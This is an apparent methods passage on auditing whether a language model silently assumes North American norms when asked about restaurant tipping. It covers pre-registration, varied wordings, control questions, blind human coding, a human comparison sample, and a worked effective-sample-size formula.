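Suppose an auditor wants to know which country a model assumes when someone asks, "How much should I tip in a restaurant?" Americans usually tip 15% to 20%, while people in Japan generally don't tip. Canadians tip about as much as Americans, so the claim to test is that the model gives North American advice without saying so.

| Step | Flaw it guards against |
|---|---|
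| Publish the claim, analysis and exclusion rules before collecting answers | choosing the format or subset with the most striking result |
| Fix the model version and settings, record the dates, and repeat some prompts at the end | a silent update by the provider |
| Write 100 versions of the question with no country, currency or local spelling | a result that depends on one phrasing |
| Collect written answers first, then use multiple choice in both orders with an "it depends where you are" option | forced choices and habits about position |
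| Repeat the question for ten named countries | mistaking ignorance for a default |
| Add questions with the same answer everywhere, such as how to work out 10% of a bill | coders who see signs of a country where there are none |
| Keep refusals and unclear answers as separate categories | exclusions that change the result |
| Have two people code the answers in random order, without knowing which model wrote them | coders' expectations |
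| Put the question to people in the same ten countries | an outdated or second-hand yardstick |

Khan and colleagues recommend publishing the plan in advance, a common practice in the social sciences. The control questions serve the same purpose as the control images in tests of illusions. The rule about exclusions matters because dropping participants changed the Zulu result in Segall's survey.

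The auditor should spend the budget on different wordings more than on repeats. Answers to the same wording tend to agree, so each repeat adds little information. A formula from survey research, which Didenko and colleagues also discuss, estimates how many independent answers a set is worth:

effective number = (total answers) / (1 + ρ × (repeats per wording − 1))

Here ρ measures how similar repeated answers to the same wording are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.9, 200 answers from 10 wordings with 20 repeats each carry about as much information as 11 independent answers. If the 200 answers come from 100 wordings with two repeats each, they carry about as much as 105.

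Wang and Suresh's study is a good example to follow for coding the answers. They hid the models' names, shuffled the answers and used a human coder, rather than a language model that might apply its own default. The tipping audit needs labels for North American advice, advice for another single country, advice for several countries, general advice and a question about location. The coding rules should also specify in advance how to label ambiguous answers, such as one that begins "it depends" and then discusses only the United States.

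People in the comparison sample would first reply to the original question as if a stranger had asked it online, and then say what is usual where they live. The first replies would show whether people also assume a country, and coders would receive them mixed in with the models' answers. The second replies would give a current baseline for the ten countries.

Suppose that when a question about tipping names no country, 70% of the model's written answers give North American advice without saying so. If the model gives the right local advice 95% of the time when the prompt does name a country, it has a strong default that isn't caused by a lack of information about other countries. If it is right only half the time, it may lack that information or fail to use it. The audit can also compare the model with a sample of people who get the same question from a stranger. If most of them ask where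 the stranger is, the model is making an assumption that people would avoid. If most answer for their own country, the model is doing what an American would do, but for users all over the world.
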